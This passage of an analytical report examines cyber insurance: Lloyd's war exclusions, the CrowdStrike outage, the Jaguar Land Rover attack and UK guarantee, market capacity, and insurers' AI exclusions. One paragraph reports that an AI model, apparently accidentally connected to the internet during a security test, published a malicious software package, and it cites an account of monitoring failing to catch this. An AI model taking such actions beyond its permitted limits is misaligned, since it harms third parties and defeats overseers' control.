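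If the attack is not part of a war, the company recovers most of its loss. Ukraine would probably count as an impacted state if its banks and energy firms stopped working. The insurer could then refuse to pay for computers there but would have to pay for those elsewhere, including the United States, where Merck had most of its losses. It could refuse to pay for the US computers only if the malware also badly disrupted an essential service in the United States, making it an impacted state too. Merck and its insurers disputed the word "hostile", but the next such case could depend on the words "as part of a war", with almost as much money at stake.

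A ransom attack on a single manufacturer is simpler. If there is no war and no country loses an essential service, the insurer pays up to the policy limit even if the hackers work for a foreign intelligence service, so nobody needs to settle who ordered the attack. Coverage is less certain if the victim is a payment processor or a large hospital group, because the failure of one such firm could harm a whole country. AIG and Zurich have written versions in which an attack that affects only the policyholder cannot trigger this part of the exclusion.

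Under LMA 5564A, by contrast, the insurer could refuse the manufacturer's claim if it proved that the hackers acted under a state's direction or control. Proof that a government merely tolerated a criminal gang would not be enough.

In the third case, hackers shut down a country's power grid for a week and no government names a culprit. The damage is clearly large enough for the exclusion to apply, but the insurer must also prove that a state was responsible. It can use technical evidence without an official statement. If that evidence falls short, the insurer must pay every client with a valid claim, which is the accumulation of losses that Lloyd's wanted to prevent.

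Many of those claims might also fail because Lloyd's accepts clauses that pair a war exclusion with a broad infrastructure exclusion. AXA XL and the broker Marsh have both drafted such clauses. Marsh's infrastructure exclusion does not apply to infrastructure the policyholder controls, so the grid operator might keep its cover while its customers lost theirs. Insurers can usually prove that a power failure occurred much more easily than they can prove who caused it.

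### The insurers' case

Insurers' main argument for the exclusion is that one attack could bring more claims than they can pay, even though each policy has a limit. Lloyd's acknowledges in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) that attacks without a state behind them can also cause systemic losses, and that many state attacks do not. It argues for singling out states because a state may want another country to stop functioning, and so may deliberately try to cause failures across the whole economy. A ransom gang has less reason to do so, because it needs victims who can still pay.

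The Swiss Re Institute, part of a large reinsurer, worked with the London School of Economics to study the risks that 91 large American companies disclosed to investors. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, the institute said that systemic risks such as "extreme cyber accumulation" exceed private insurers' capacity by definition. This claim is an assumption about the worst events, not a measurement of insurers' capital.

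The solvency argument is convincing for an attack that disables a major economy, but less so as a defence of the boundary Lloyd's chose. The exclusion reduces the losses a syndicate could accumulate but does not cap them. A syndicate that uses LMA 5567A could still face thousands of claims from firms outside the country under attack, or from a criminal attack of any size.

### The objections of buyers and brokers

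Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) accused Lloyd's of broadening the traditional exclusion when policyholders already had trouble finding adequate cyber cover. The complaint is fair if the old clause is read as the New Jersey judges read it, because the new clauses can exclude malware losses even when no one has used armed force. But LMA 5566 and LMA 5567 leave far more state attacks covered than the broad reading of "hostile" sought by Merck's insurers would have.

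Buyers also object that they cannot tell how much an attack must harm a state before the exclusion applies. The clauses list some essential services, such as finance, health and utilities, but do not define a "major" detrimental impact, although Lloyd's requires clear definitions of all key terms. Simmons & Simmons ask how long an impairment must last, and whether the exclusion still applies if a state quickly restores its security. They regard preventing a country from functioning as a high threshold. A high threshold favours the policyholder in court, where the insurer must prove that it was met, but buyers still cannot know in advance whether a claim will succeed.

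Firms need money within days of an attack, but investigators may need months to establish whether a state was behind it. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers might pay for the immediate response and reserve the right to refuse the rest. Governments may stay silent to protect intelligence sources or avoid a diplomatic quarrel. A multinational could face conflicting official statements, because the clause refers to the government of the country where each affected computer is located. Lloyd's said that robust wordings would reduce disputes, but Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported fears that the difficulty of identifying state backing would cause more of them.

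Pressure from brokers had some effect. Marsh feared that insurers would inadvertently exclude attacks unrelated to a war, so it negotiated with the reinsurer Munich Re. Marsh said in *Moving towards clarity* that Munich Re had responded to several of its concerns. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) contains the same exception as LMA 5567 for computers outside an impacted state.

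The remaining objection is that firms lose cover when losing it hurts far more than in an ordinary year, and clearer drafting cannot fix this. The exclusion takes effect when an attack has disabled much of a country, so a firm's customers, suppliers and bank may be in trouble at the same time. Insurers can reply only that they could not afford to pay everyone, which is also the main argument for a state backstop.

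### Later rules and the first live tests

In May 2024 Lloyd's stopped granting exemptions from its rules and extended the rules to cyber reinsurance. Some policies had covered wartime cyber attacks on computers outside the warring countries, but from 1 January 2025 syndicates could offer that cover only through a clear and separate grant, such as a dedicated product. A company hit by a wartime attack like NotPetya would therefore need to have bought that specific cover.

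Insurers soon began selling cover for the excluded attacks. In April, Canopius (2026) launched cover for state attacks that occur during a physical war or significantly affect a country's operations. It offers this on a limited basis, alongside cyber policies on which it is the lead insurer. This could remove much of the dispute over attribution, because Canopius covers the client whether or not a state was responsible, though the limits may differ.

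In July the Lloyd's insurer Antares backed similar cover for American power, water and gas operators, with a cap for each client and another for the whole scheme. Musselwhite (2026), in *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers*, quotes Antares's underwriter as saying that attribution had left clients "facing real coverage uncertainty". The cap on the whole scheme limits accumulation directly, which the exclusion cannot do, but it could leave operators without full payment if many claimed at once. Neither company's announcement gave a price or the size of the limits, so the products are not yet evidence that insurers can cover this risk on a large scale.

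Iran's war with the United States and Israel made the exclusions a practical concern in 2026. On 11 March, a destructive attack shut down the global operations of Stryker, an American medical device maker. Insurance News' *Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate* called it the first confirmed Iranian attack since the war began. Handala, a pro-Palestinian hacking group with links to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had erased data from more than 200,000 systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026).

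For a firm in Stryker's position with an LMA 5567A clause, coverage would depend largely on Handala's relationship with the Iranian government. If the insurer proved that Iran directed or controlled the group and that the attack was part of the war, it would owe nothing. If Handala only sympathised with Iran, the attack was not a state cyber operation. The insurer might still argue that the clause also excludes losses arising "directly or indirectly" from war, whoever the attacker was. The firm could answer that this reading would make the separate paragraph on wartime cyber operations pointless. The firm's argument is stronger, but an insurer would still contest a large claim.

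Courts have yet to settle such arguments, and in March 2026 Simmons & Simmons described the new cyber wordings as largely untested. The firm also thought that an English court might well have decided Merck's case differently, so the New Jersey ruling may not help policyholders in London.

In August American prosecutors charged 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards over intrusions into companies. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) says that cyber policies should probably pay for such attacks, but that slow attribution and mismatched exclusions could hold up claims. When a firm buys layers of cover from different insurers, one insurer's clause may exclude an attack that another's does not.

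### Attacks by AI agents

The LMA clauses do not mention AI. They apply to the use of a computer system by a state, at its direction or under its control, so a criminal's AI agent falls outside them however much damage it does. A state's AI agent that exceeded its instructions would be a harder case, but the insurer could argue, probably correctly, that the state used a computer system when it launched the agent.

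AI may also make attribution harder. In *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State* (Hinton, 2026), Jake Bernardes, security chief at Gambit Security, says that AI agents let a single unskilled person pass for a state. A review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, summarised in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026), found that recent state-backed attacks had mostly exploited known flaws and had not relied on autonomous AI. If criminals can look sophisticated and states often use ordinary methods, an insurer can infer little about the attacker from how sophisticated the attack was.

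Sometimes no human attacker intends the harm. During a security test in 2026, a configuration error connected Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they were all security companies' test systems, according to *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026). Because no state was involved, an insurer could not have used the Lloyd's exclusion even if the package had spread to thousands of firms. Hinton instead repeats the insurance writer Erin Kenneally's question of whether an AI provider's liability policy would pay if customers sued over break-ins by the provider's agents.

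## Two shocks without a state scheme: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

The Lloyd's exclusion did not help insurers in two of the most disruptive cyber events that followed it. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers by mistake. In August 2025 hackers halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which reportedly had no cyber policy to which the exclusion could apply. No state scheme shared the losses from either event. Insurers got through the CrowdStrike failure mainly because their policies left most of the loss with the victims. The British government improvised a response to the JLR attack.

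### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can detect every program that starts and every file that changes. But a fault there crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike puts each new version of its Windows program through a Microsoft testing scheme. Between versions, it sends out small files that describe the latest methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code, so new ones could reach customers without repeating Microsoft's tests.

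In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months because the tests and the first few files had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to read the missing input.

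On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific condition in the 21st position. The file passed the company's checking tool because the tool was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines the program tried to read the 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again on restarting and technicians had to repair them by hand.

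CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft. The file did so much damage in so little time because CrowdStrike had not released it in stages. If the company had first sent it to 1% of those devices and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new files.

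An insurer that only counts how many clients use each supplier would miss differences in how suppliers release updates. A supplier that updates every customer at once can produce a much larger accumulation of losses than one that has as many customers but starts with a small group.

### Why insurers could absorb the loss

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4bn in direct losses. It expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5bn to $1.1bn. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that cyber insurers worldwide would pay $400m to $1.5bn. Both firms published within days of the outage, so they modelled who used CrowdStrike and what those companies' policies might cover rather than counting claims. The two ranges overlap but aren't directly comparable,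 because Parametrix included only Fortune 500 companies.

Most of the gap between the economic and the insured loss comes from how cyber policies treat interruptions. Policies usually cover lost income only after a waiting period, often of 8 to 12 hours, which is a retention measured in time. If a firm with a 12-hour waiting period loses $1m for each day its systems are down and recovers in ten hours, it loses about $417,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If it needs three days, it loses $3m and can claim $2.5m, subject to the policy's limit.

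Many firms restored their systems within about a day. Delta Air Lines took about five days and estimated that the outage cost it $500m. Ten days after releasing the faulty file, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Low limits also protected insurers. Parametrix attributed its low estimate of the insured share to these limits and to large retentions. Some policies paid less for a supplier's mistake than for an attack, or did not cover mistakes at all. Many smaller firms had no cyber insurance.

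The CrowdStrike outage offers insurers some reassurance, but less than its size suggests. Waiting periods protect them almost completely against short outages but hardly at all against long ones, so a pool of these policies can lose little in several short outages and then have to cover most of the loss from a long one. The faulty file also left customers' data intact. If someone sent malware as destructive as NotPetya through an update channel as widely used as CrowdStrike's, few victims would recover within the waiting period.

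### Five weeks without production at JLR

The attack on JLR affected far fewer computers but lasted much longer. It happened on 31 August 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). JLR shut down its systems, production stopped around the world, and the company built no cars in September. Its British plants normally make about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). JLR began manufacturing again on 8 October. Production was back to normal by mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

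JLR (2025) reported £196m of costs from the attack in the quarter to September, and a further £64m for the following quarter. Those sums exclude the profit lost on cars it could not build. For the full financial year, JLR (2026) reported profit before tax and exceptional items of £14m, down from £2.5bn. It also blamed American tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the accounts do not show how much of the fall the attack caused.

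The usual estimate of the Jaguar Land Rover attack's national cost comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies cyber events by severity. It estimated a loss of £1.9bn, within a modelled range of £1.6bn to £2.1bn, and more than 5,000 affected organisations (Wells, 2025). The centre considers six kinds of cost, including the victim's lost business, repairs to its systems and its suppliers' lost business (*JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, Infosecurity Magazine). It put the attack in the third of its five categories.

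Most of those 5,000 organisations had no malware on their networks. They made parts for JLR, carried them or sold the finished cars, and they lost money because JLR had stopped. Insurers cannot find this form of correlation by asking clients which software they run. The losses may also fall outside the suppliers' own cyber policies, which usually pay when a firm's systems fail or when a company it relies on for services fails, not when its main customer stops ordering.

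JLR seems to have had no cyber insurance. TechInformed's *jlr was in process of cyber insurance deal* relays a report in the trade publication The Insurer that the company had been arranging cover through the broker Lockton but had not bought it before the attack. The report relied on three unnamed people in the cyber insurance market, and JLR declined to comment. If the report is right, insurers had been willing to discuss terms with JLR, so their fear of catastrophe does not explain why the company had no policy.

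### The government's £1.5bn guarantee

JLR asked UK Export Finance, a government agency that backs loans to exporters, to guarantee borrowing of up to £1.5bn for up to five years. Under such a guarantee, banks lend the money and the state pays them if the borrower defaults.

The agency's chief executive, Tim Reid, explained the problem in a letter to the business secretary on 25 September. UK Export Finance (2025) considered the risk acceptable and the premium adequate, but it already had exposure to JLR, and another £1.5bn would be a large amount to risk on one company at a very uncertain time. That put the deal outside the criteria agreed with the Treasury, so Reid needed a written instruction to go ahead. A private insurer limits its exposure to a single client for the same reason, but no minister can order it to exceed the limit.

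The instruction came the next day. Kyle (2025), in *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)*, cited the 34,000 people JLR employs in Britain and the roughly 120,000 in its supply chain. Many of the suppliers are small firms that could not survive without JLR's business.

JLR secured the guaranteed loan in October 2025 and had borrowed nothing under it by the end of December. The loan was still undrawn on 31 March 2026 and on 30 June, when JLR (2026) reported £5.9bn of cash and available credit, including the £1.5bn. JLR had also signed a £2bn short-term bridge loan with private lenders on 22 September 2025, before the minister acted. At the end of that month it had £6.6bn of cash and available credit without the state's help.

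In hindsight, JLR probably did not need the guarantee, but the government had to decide while the factories were still shut and nobody could be sure when they would reopen.

### Did the guarantee reward the uninsured?

Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, warned that other companies might now see no need to buy cyber insurance or spend money on security. He called this "the real moral hazard issue" in RUSI's *'Moral hazard' warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025). When firms never buy cover, the more exact term is charity hazard.

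Ciaran Martin, who chairs the technical committee of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, called the guarantee an "unfortunate precedent" because the government had stepped in for one company without clear criteria. Some reports attributed this view to the centre, but Beauceron Security's *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity insurers of last resort?* records that Martin was speaking personally.

The guarantee was worth less to JLR than the headline figure suggests. A policyholder keeps an insurance payout, but JLR would have had to repay any money it borrowed, and the agency charges a premium for its guarantee. JLR's shareholders still bore its losses. The case gives finance directors little reason to cancel a cyber policy, although a very large employer, unlike a small firm, might conclude that the government would not let it run out of cash.

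The government's main reply was that it was trying to save the suppliers. The committee of MPs that examined the decision asked why the help had gone to JLR instead. In an October letter, summarised by Beyond the Vote, a website that digests parliamentary papers, Kyle said that helping suppliers one at a time would have required lengthy checks and that many of the smaller ones might have failed the agency's credit tests (Beyond the Vote, 2025). In November he added that JLR was best placed to know what its suppliers needed and that a guarantee was the quickest way to get cash to JLR (Beyond the Vote, *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee*, 2025).

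The need was real, but the guarantee was a poor way to meet it. JLR alone decided whether and when to borrow, and by June 2026 it had borrowed nothing, so none of the guaranteed money had reached a supplier. The guarantee may have made JLR more willing to spend its own cash on suppliers, but that is hard to tell from outside the company. The rescue was least likely to reach the firms that supply JLR's suppliers, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that Kyle later acknowledged the government cannot directly track them.

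Martin's complaint about criteria is therefore stronger than the one that JLR got a reward. A scheme designed in advance could have specified which firms qualify, what they must have done to protect themselves, and how money reaches businesses further down the supply chain. Ministers had to settle these questions in a few days.

### How much worse it could be

Both events were far smaller than the catastrophes that insurers model. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which hackers attack a major payments system and the disruption spreads through the world economy. They estimated the loss at $3.5 trillion of global output over five years, as a weighted average of three levels of severity. A payments system is a reasonable choice of target because, according to the Swiss Re study that Hinton summarised, three companies process 97% of the world's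 credit card transactions.

The Cambridge centre had also worked on an earlier model of malware spreading around the world, which Bateman cited for a loss of up to $193bn. In that model's worst case, insurers paid about $27bn.

The table compares these figures with expected global cyber premiums for 2026, which Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) puts at $16.4bn.

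| Event or scenario | Economic loss | Insured loss | Economic loss as a multiple of 2026 cyber premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10bn | More than $3bn, mostly on property policies | 0.6 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4bn, Fortune 500 only | $0.4bn to $1.5bn | 0.3 |
| JLR, 2025 | About $2.5bn, Britain only | JLR reportedly uninsured | 0.15 |
| Global malware model | Up to $193bn | About $27bn | 12 |
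| Payments attack model | $3.5tn over five years | No comparable figure | 213 |

The last row is the least useful for deciding how large a backstop should be, though advocates of a backstop tend to quote it. Lost output includes unearned wages and forgone purchases, and most of it would never become an insurance claim. The malware model is more informative. Its insured loss equals about 20 months of today's cyber premiums, which would make a terrible but conceivable year for the industry. It also implies that victims would bear about 86% of the damage themselves. More businesses have cyber cover now than when the model came out, so the insured share could be larger.

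Any of these models could be badly wrong. Hurricane modellers have data from a century of storms, but for global cyber attacks modellers have only NotPetya, WannaCry and a few near misses.

### How much the private market can pay

Premiums are only a rough guide to what insurers could pay, because in a very bad year they pay claims out of capital. Much of the capital behind cyber insurance belongs to reinsurers. In the early 2020s, insurers passed around half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, a far higher share than for most other kinds of business insurance.

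Much of this reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every premium and pays the same percentage of every claim. Insurers can also buy catastrophe cover, which pays when the claims from one event exceed a set amount. The insurer and reinsurer must agree on what counts as one event, which would be hard for an attack that exploits one flaw for months.

Investors outside the insurance industry can also take on catastrophe risk by buying catastrophe bonds. They pay money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them interest. If a specified trigger occurs, some or all of the money goes to the insurer. Otherwise the investors get it back after a few years. The insurer does not have to worry about whether the investors can pay, because the money is already set aside.

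Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. It raised $45m, payable if claims from one event passed $300m. Late that year Axis, Beazley, Chubb and Swiss Re sold four more to a wider group of investors, for a total of $415m, only about 2.5% of a year's cyber premiums. The losses from CrowdStrike were too small to trigger them.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane seldom moves the stock market. An attack that stopped payments in several countries would move it, so holders of a cyber bond could lose money on the bond just as their other investments fell, and they will want a higher return for that risk. The market for cyber bonds can still grow a good deal, but this problem gets worse as the catastrophes they cover get larger.

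In September 2026, the Swiss Re Institute judged extreme cyber accumulation to be beyond private capacity. As Hinton reports, it called for layers that combine public money, insurance and reinsurance, and instruments such as catastrophe bonds, rather than for the state to take over the risk. A state layer above the reinsurers would cap their losses and let them sell more cover below it, so Swiss Re has an interest in this view, though that does not make it wrong.

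The market meanwhile shows no sign of running short of capital. Earlier the same month, Swiss Re forecast that global premiums would rise to $17.1bn in 2027. It said supply exceeds demand and cyber rates had fallen for a fourth year running, by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* puts North America's share of the premiums at $10.7bn and Europe's at $3.4bn, and attributes the smaller fall in 2026 to pressure on American insurers to protect their profits. Rates in Britain kept falling after the attack on JLR. Dyson (2026) reported that they were falling by 7% on average while American prices were almost flat, and that insurers and brokers still thought prices high enough to cover the risk.

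These facts are compatible with the institute's warning because they concern a different part of the risk. An insurer that excludes crippling state attacks and keeps its limits low doesn't have to charge for much of the catastrophe risk. In the earlier example of 10,000 policies, excluding the shared failure cut the premium by about two thirds. Insurers are willing to compete for the remaining risk. S&P Global noted that the attacks of 2025 had left insurers mostly unscathed, partly because many of the losses were uninsured. A run of years like that attracts capital.

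Insurers can accumulate more exposure even as cover gets cheaper. If premiums grew from $16.4bn to $17.1bn while rates fell by another 5%, insurers would be selling almost 10% more cover for about 4% more money. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes one future in which prices adjust gradually and insurers stay profitable. In another, insurers undercharge for a year or two, then raise premiums sharply and cut cover, as they did in 2021.

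Although prices have fallen, Swiss Re found that the share of businesses with cyber cover had barely changed in any customer group. Intelligent Insurer's *Large corporates may have to double their cyber limits* (2026) reports that the reinsurer thinks some of the largest buyers may need to double their limits. A backstop could let insurers offer those higher limits, but it would do less for companies that were offered ordinary cover and did not buy it.

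### AI-assisted attacks reach the market

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The centre said that the methods were familiar but had become faster and cheaper, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Swiss Re takes a similar view of insured losses, arguing in *AI turbocharging old cyber threats, Swiss Re warns* that AI amplifies risks insurers already know and does not create new categories of loss.

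AI's effect on insurers depends on which known risks it amplifies. The American cyber insurer Coalition warned in November that AI could raise claims and premiums as email scams and payment fraud become more common (Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*). Those losses mostly hit one company at a time. If AI doubles them, insurers can roughly double that part of the premium and keep offering cover. But AI can also find flaws in software that millions of firms use, which increases the chance of a correlated loss that a higher premium may never cover.

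The PHP emergency of October 2026 was a near miss of that second kind. An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. News had leaked early, and many website owners feared that attackers using AI would strike before they could install the fixes. Some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

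AI helped the defenders here, since the researchers found the flaws and reported them. It also left every affected website with the same few days to act. Even without a break-in, a business that took its site offline as a precaution lost sales. Insurers would have to decide whether a policy that covers system failures also covers a voluntary shutdown. If the closure was brief, the policy would probably pay nothing because the site would be back online before the waiting period ended, as happened with many of CrowdStrike's customers.

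Insurers' prices had hardly responded to AI by the autumn. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold, but Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found two weeks before the PHP emergency that such warnings had not affected cyber rates. Dimon's figure is a banker's impression, and insurers cannot base premiums on it. AI-related claims had also been limited so far, according to Risk & Insurance, so insurers had few losses to point to. The credit-rating firm Moody's was more worried that premiums were falling while attacks accelerated. It also saw silent cover returning to property and liability policies whose prices do not allow for it, according to Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*. If that is right, a large AI-assisted attack could produce most of its claims outside the cyber market, as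 NotPetya did.

Some insurers want cyber policy wording to stay broad. The head of cyber at HSB, an American insurer, argues in *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) that ordinary cyber policies should keep covering AI-powered attacks. One practical reason to agree is that an insurer that excluded such attacks would have to show that the attacker had used AI, and stolen data looks the same whether a person or a program took it.

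## Insurers' exclusion of AI losses in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have reacted more strongly to the AI their clients use than to the AI attackers use. A firm's chatbot can defame a stranger or give a customer dangerous advice with no hacker involved, and the victim's claim may fall under a liability policy written without such systems in mind. This is another case of silent cover, and in late 2025 a number of American insurers were asking regulators for permission to remove it.

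### What the new clauses exclude

Most sizeable American firms have commercial general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues them over bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Many insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of Verisk. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a policy no longer pays for any of these harms when generative AI causes them.

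The ISO clauses apply only to general liability policies and only to generative AI, so if a simple warehouse robot miscalculates a distance and hits a visitor, its owner would probably still be covered. But the words "arising out of" could extend the exclusion to losses in which generative AI played only a small part. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares insurers' public documents with a list of 55 AI threats. It counts only three as clearly excluded by the ISO wording, but warns that a literal reading could exclude many more.

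W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a far broader clause for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. The clause excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Hinton adds that the exclusion extends to staff training, dealings with AI vendors and public statements about AI. The policy pays nothing if shareholders sue an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI can do or for disclosing too little about it.

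The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion matters because American liability policies usually pay for the policyholder's lawyers as well as any damages, and insurers normally decide whether to provide a defence by reading the complaint. As CSIS points out, a claimant need only assert that AI was involved for the exclusion to apply, so the insurer could refuse to defend the case even if the assertion is false. Claimants who hope to collect from the insurer therefore have an incentive to leave AI out of the complaint.

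A court might be reluctant to enforce such a broad clause, because if most office software contains some AI, the exclusion could remove much of the coverage the client paid for. But the Merck ruling noted that courts had enforced plainly worded exclusions, and "any actual or alleged use" is fairly plain.

### Permission to exclude, and exclusions in force

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April the news site The Information found that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the companies that filed.

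An insurer with approval to use a clause must still add it to a client's policy, usually at renewal, when the client can bargain or go elsewhere. AIG obtained this option but said it had no current plans to use it. RAND, an American research institute, has no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions, according to Hinton, so the share of American policies that exclude AI remains unclear. Neither of the 80% figures measures that share, since one covers approved requests and the other covers policies that use any ISO form.

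The filings also don't show the full retreat. Insurers can sell specialist policies in a market where states don't review the wording. They can also cover AI losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's limit, which CSIS describes as the second main way insurers are reducing cover. For example, a $10m policy with no AI exclusion might pay at most $250,000 for AI losses.

The grid that CSIS reproduces as a picture of insurers' retreat is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jia and colleagues adapted it from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed. The grid sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of those losses would not be covered even if AI were not involved. An employment policy, for example, does not normally pay for a product recall.

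In a RAND study published in September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' filings and sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those that do neither. Hinton reports that the last group is the largest. The researchers identified that group by elimination, and one insurer can be in different groups for different kinds of policy. A client whose policy neither excludes nor expressly covers AI losses may reasonably expect payment if its loss fits the general terms, but it should also expect a dispute.

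AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits when people worry about silent cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says the exposure is concentrated in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology errors policies. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks at all.

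Buyers may not realise how uncertain their cover is. In an early 2025 survey of 600 corporate decision-makers by Jia and colleagues, more than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and more than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed they already had it. Some were probably right, since a policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover AI losses. But they answered before the ISO exclusions took effect, and may not have noticed a new clause at renewal.

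Most insurers have kept silent cover in place, and large firms sometimes run big risks without insurance, as JLR reportedly did. CSIS therefore overstates the position in 2026 when it argues that insurers now regulate AI by withdrawing from it, and that perhaps most businesses are effectively prohibited from any activity they cannot insure. But the filings show that insurers could withdraw quickly after a bad year, which would hurt small suppliers most if their customers insist on proof of insurance.

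### Which AI losses fail the test of insurability

Jia and colleagues also scored generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk. It failed three, listed in their research summary as maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. CSIS lists the same three in its main discussion, but its key judgments replace average loss with loss frequency.

Rare losses and very large losses need different remedies. When losses are rare, insurers have too few claims to learn from, and wider use of AI will fix that. Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough for this in the medium term. More data may help an insurer set a premium for a very large loss, but it will not make the loss smaller.

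CSIS argues that losses from convincing AI falsehoods and other AI harms vary so much that any premium is a guess. In its examples, Air Canada owed a customer C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. The engineering firm Arup lost $25m when criminals impersonated its executives on a video call. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5bn settlement over its use of pirated books. An average of these losses would be useless, but an insurer would normally price a customer complaint, a theft and a copyright case separately, as it does car accidents and oil spills.

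Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is inherently subjective, but its larger weakness is that it treats generative AI as a single risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* scores each threat separately against six criteria condensed from Berliner's, and the scores differ greatly from one threat to another.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Dependence on one foundation model |
|---|---|---|
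| Losses occur at random | Met | Met |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Met | Not met |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a price | Met | Not met |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | Met | Met |

Hallucination means that a model presents false information as fact. The first column is too generous because it treats each firm's hallucinations as independent of other firms'. The paper's own examples of shared failures include an update that makes a model hallucinate on a certain kind of question. A claim from that update would belong in both columns, and the client's policy would not distinguish between them unless the insurer had added a clause to do so. An insurer that sells hallucination cover to a thousand users of the same model therefore also covers that model's failure.

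The paper's main exercise compares the 55 threats with 26 insurance products, including six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination from public documents, then settled disagreements together. They found no relevant position in 969 of the 1,430 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 53% as affirmative cover, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded.

These percentages do not mean that insurers cover most AI losses. They largely reflect the researchers' choice of 26 products, 14 of them affirmative, and a start-up's policy counts as much as an ISO form that any American insurer can adopt. The researchers also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's advertising named it, regardless of the contract's terms, so they treat their figure for affirmative cover as an upper bound.

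A companion study matched the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products appeared to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, though none of the recorded incidents involved it. Only three appeared to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may seldom make the news, so the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that nobody needs the cover. Insurers can measure drift, which makes it easier to insure.

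More important for accumulation, none of the 26 products covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one foundation model fails.
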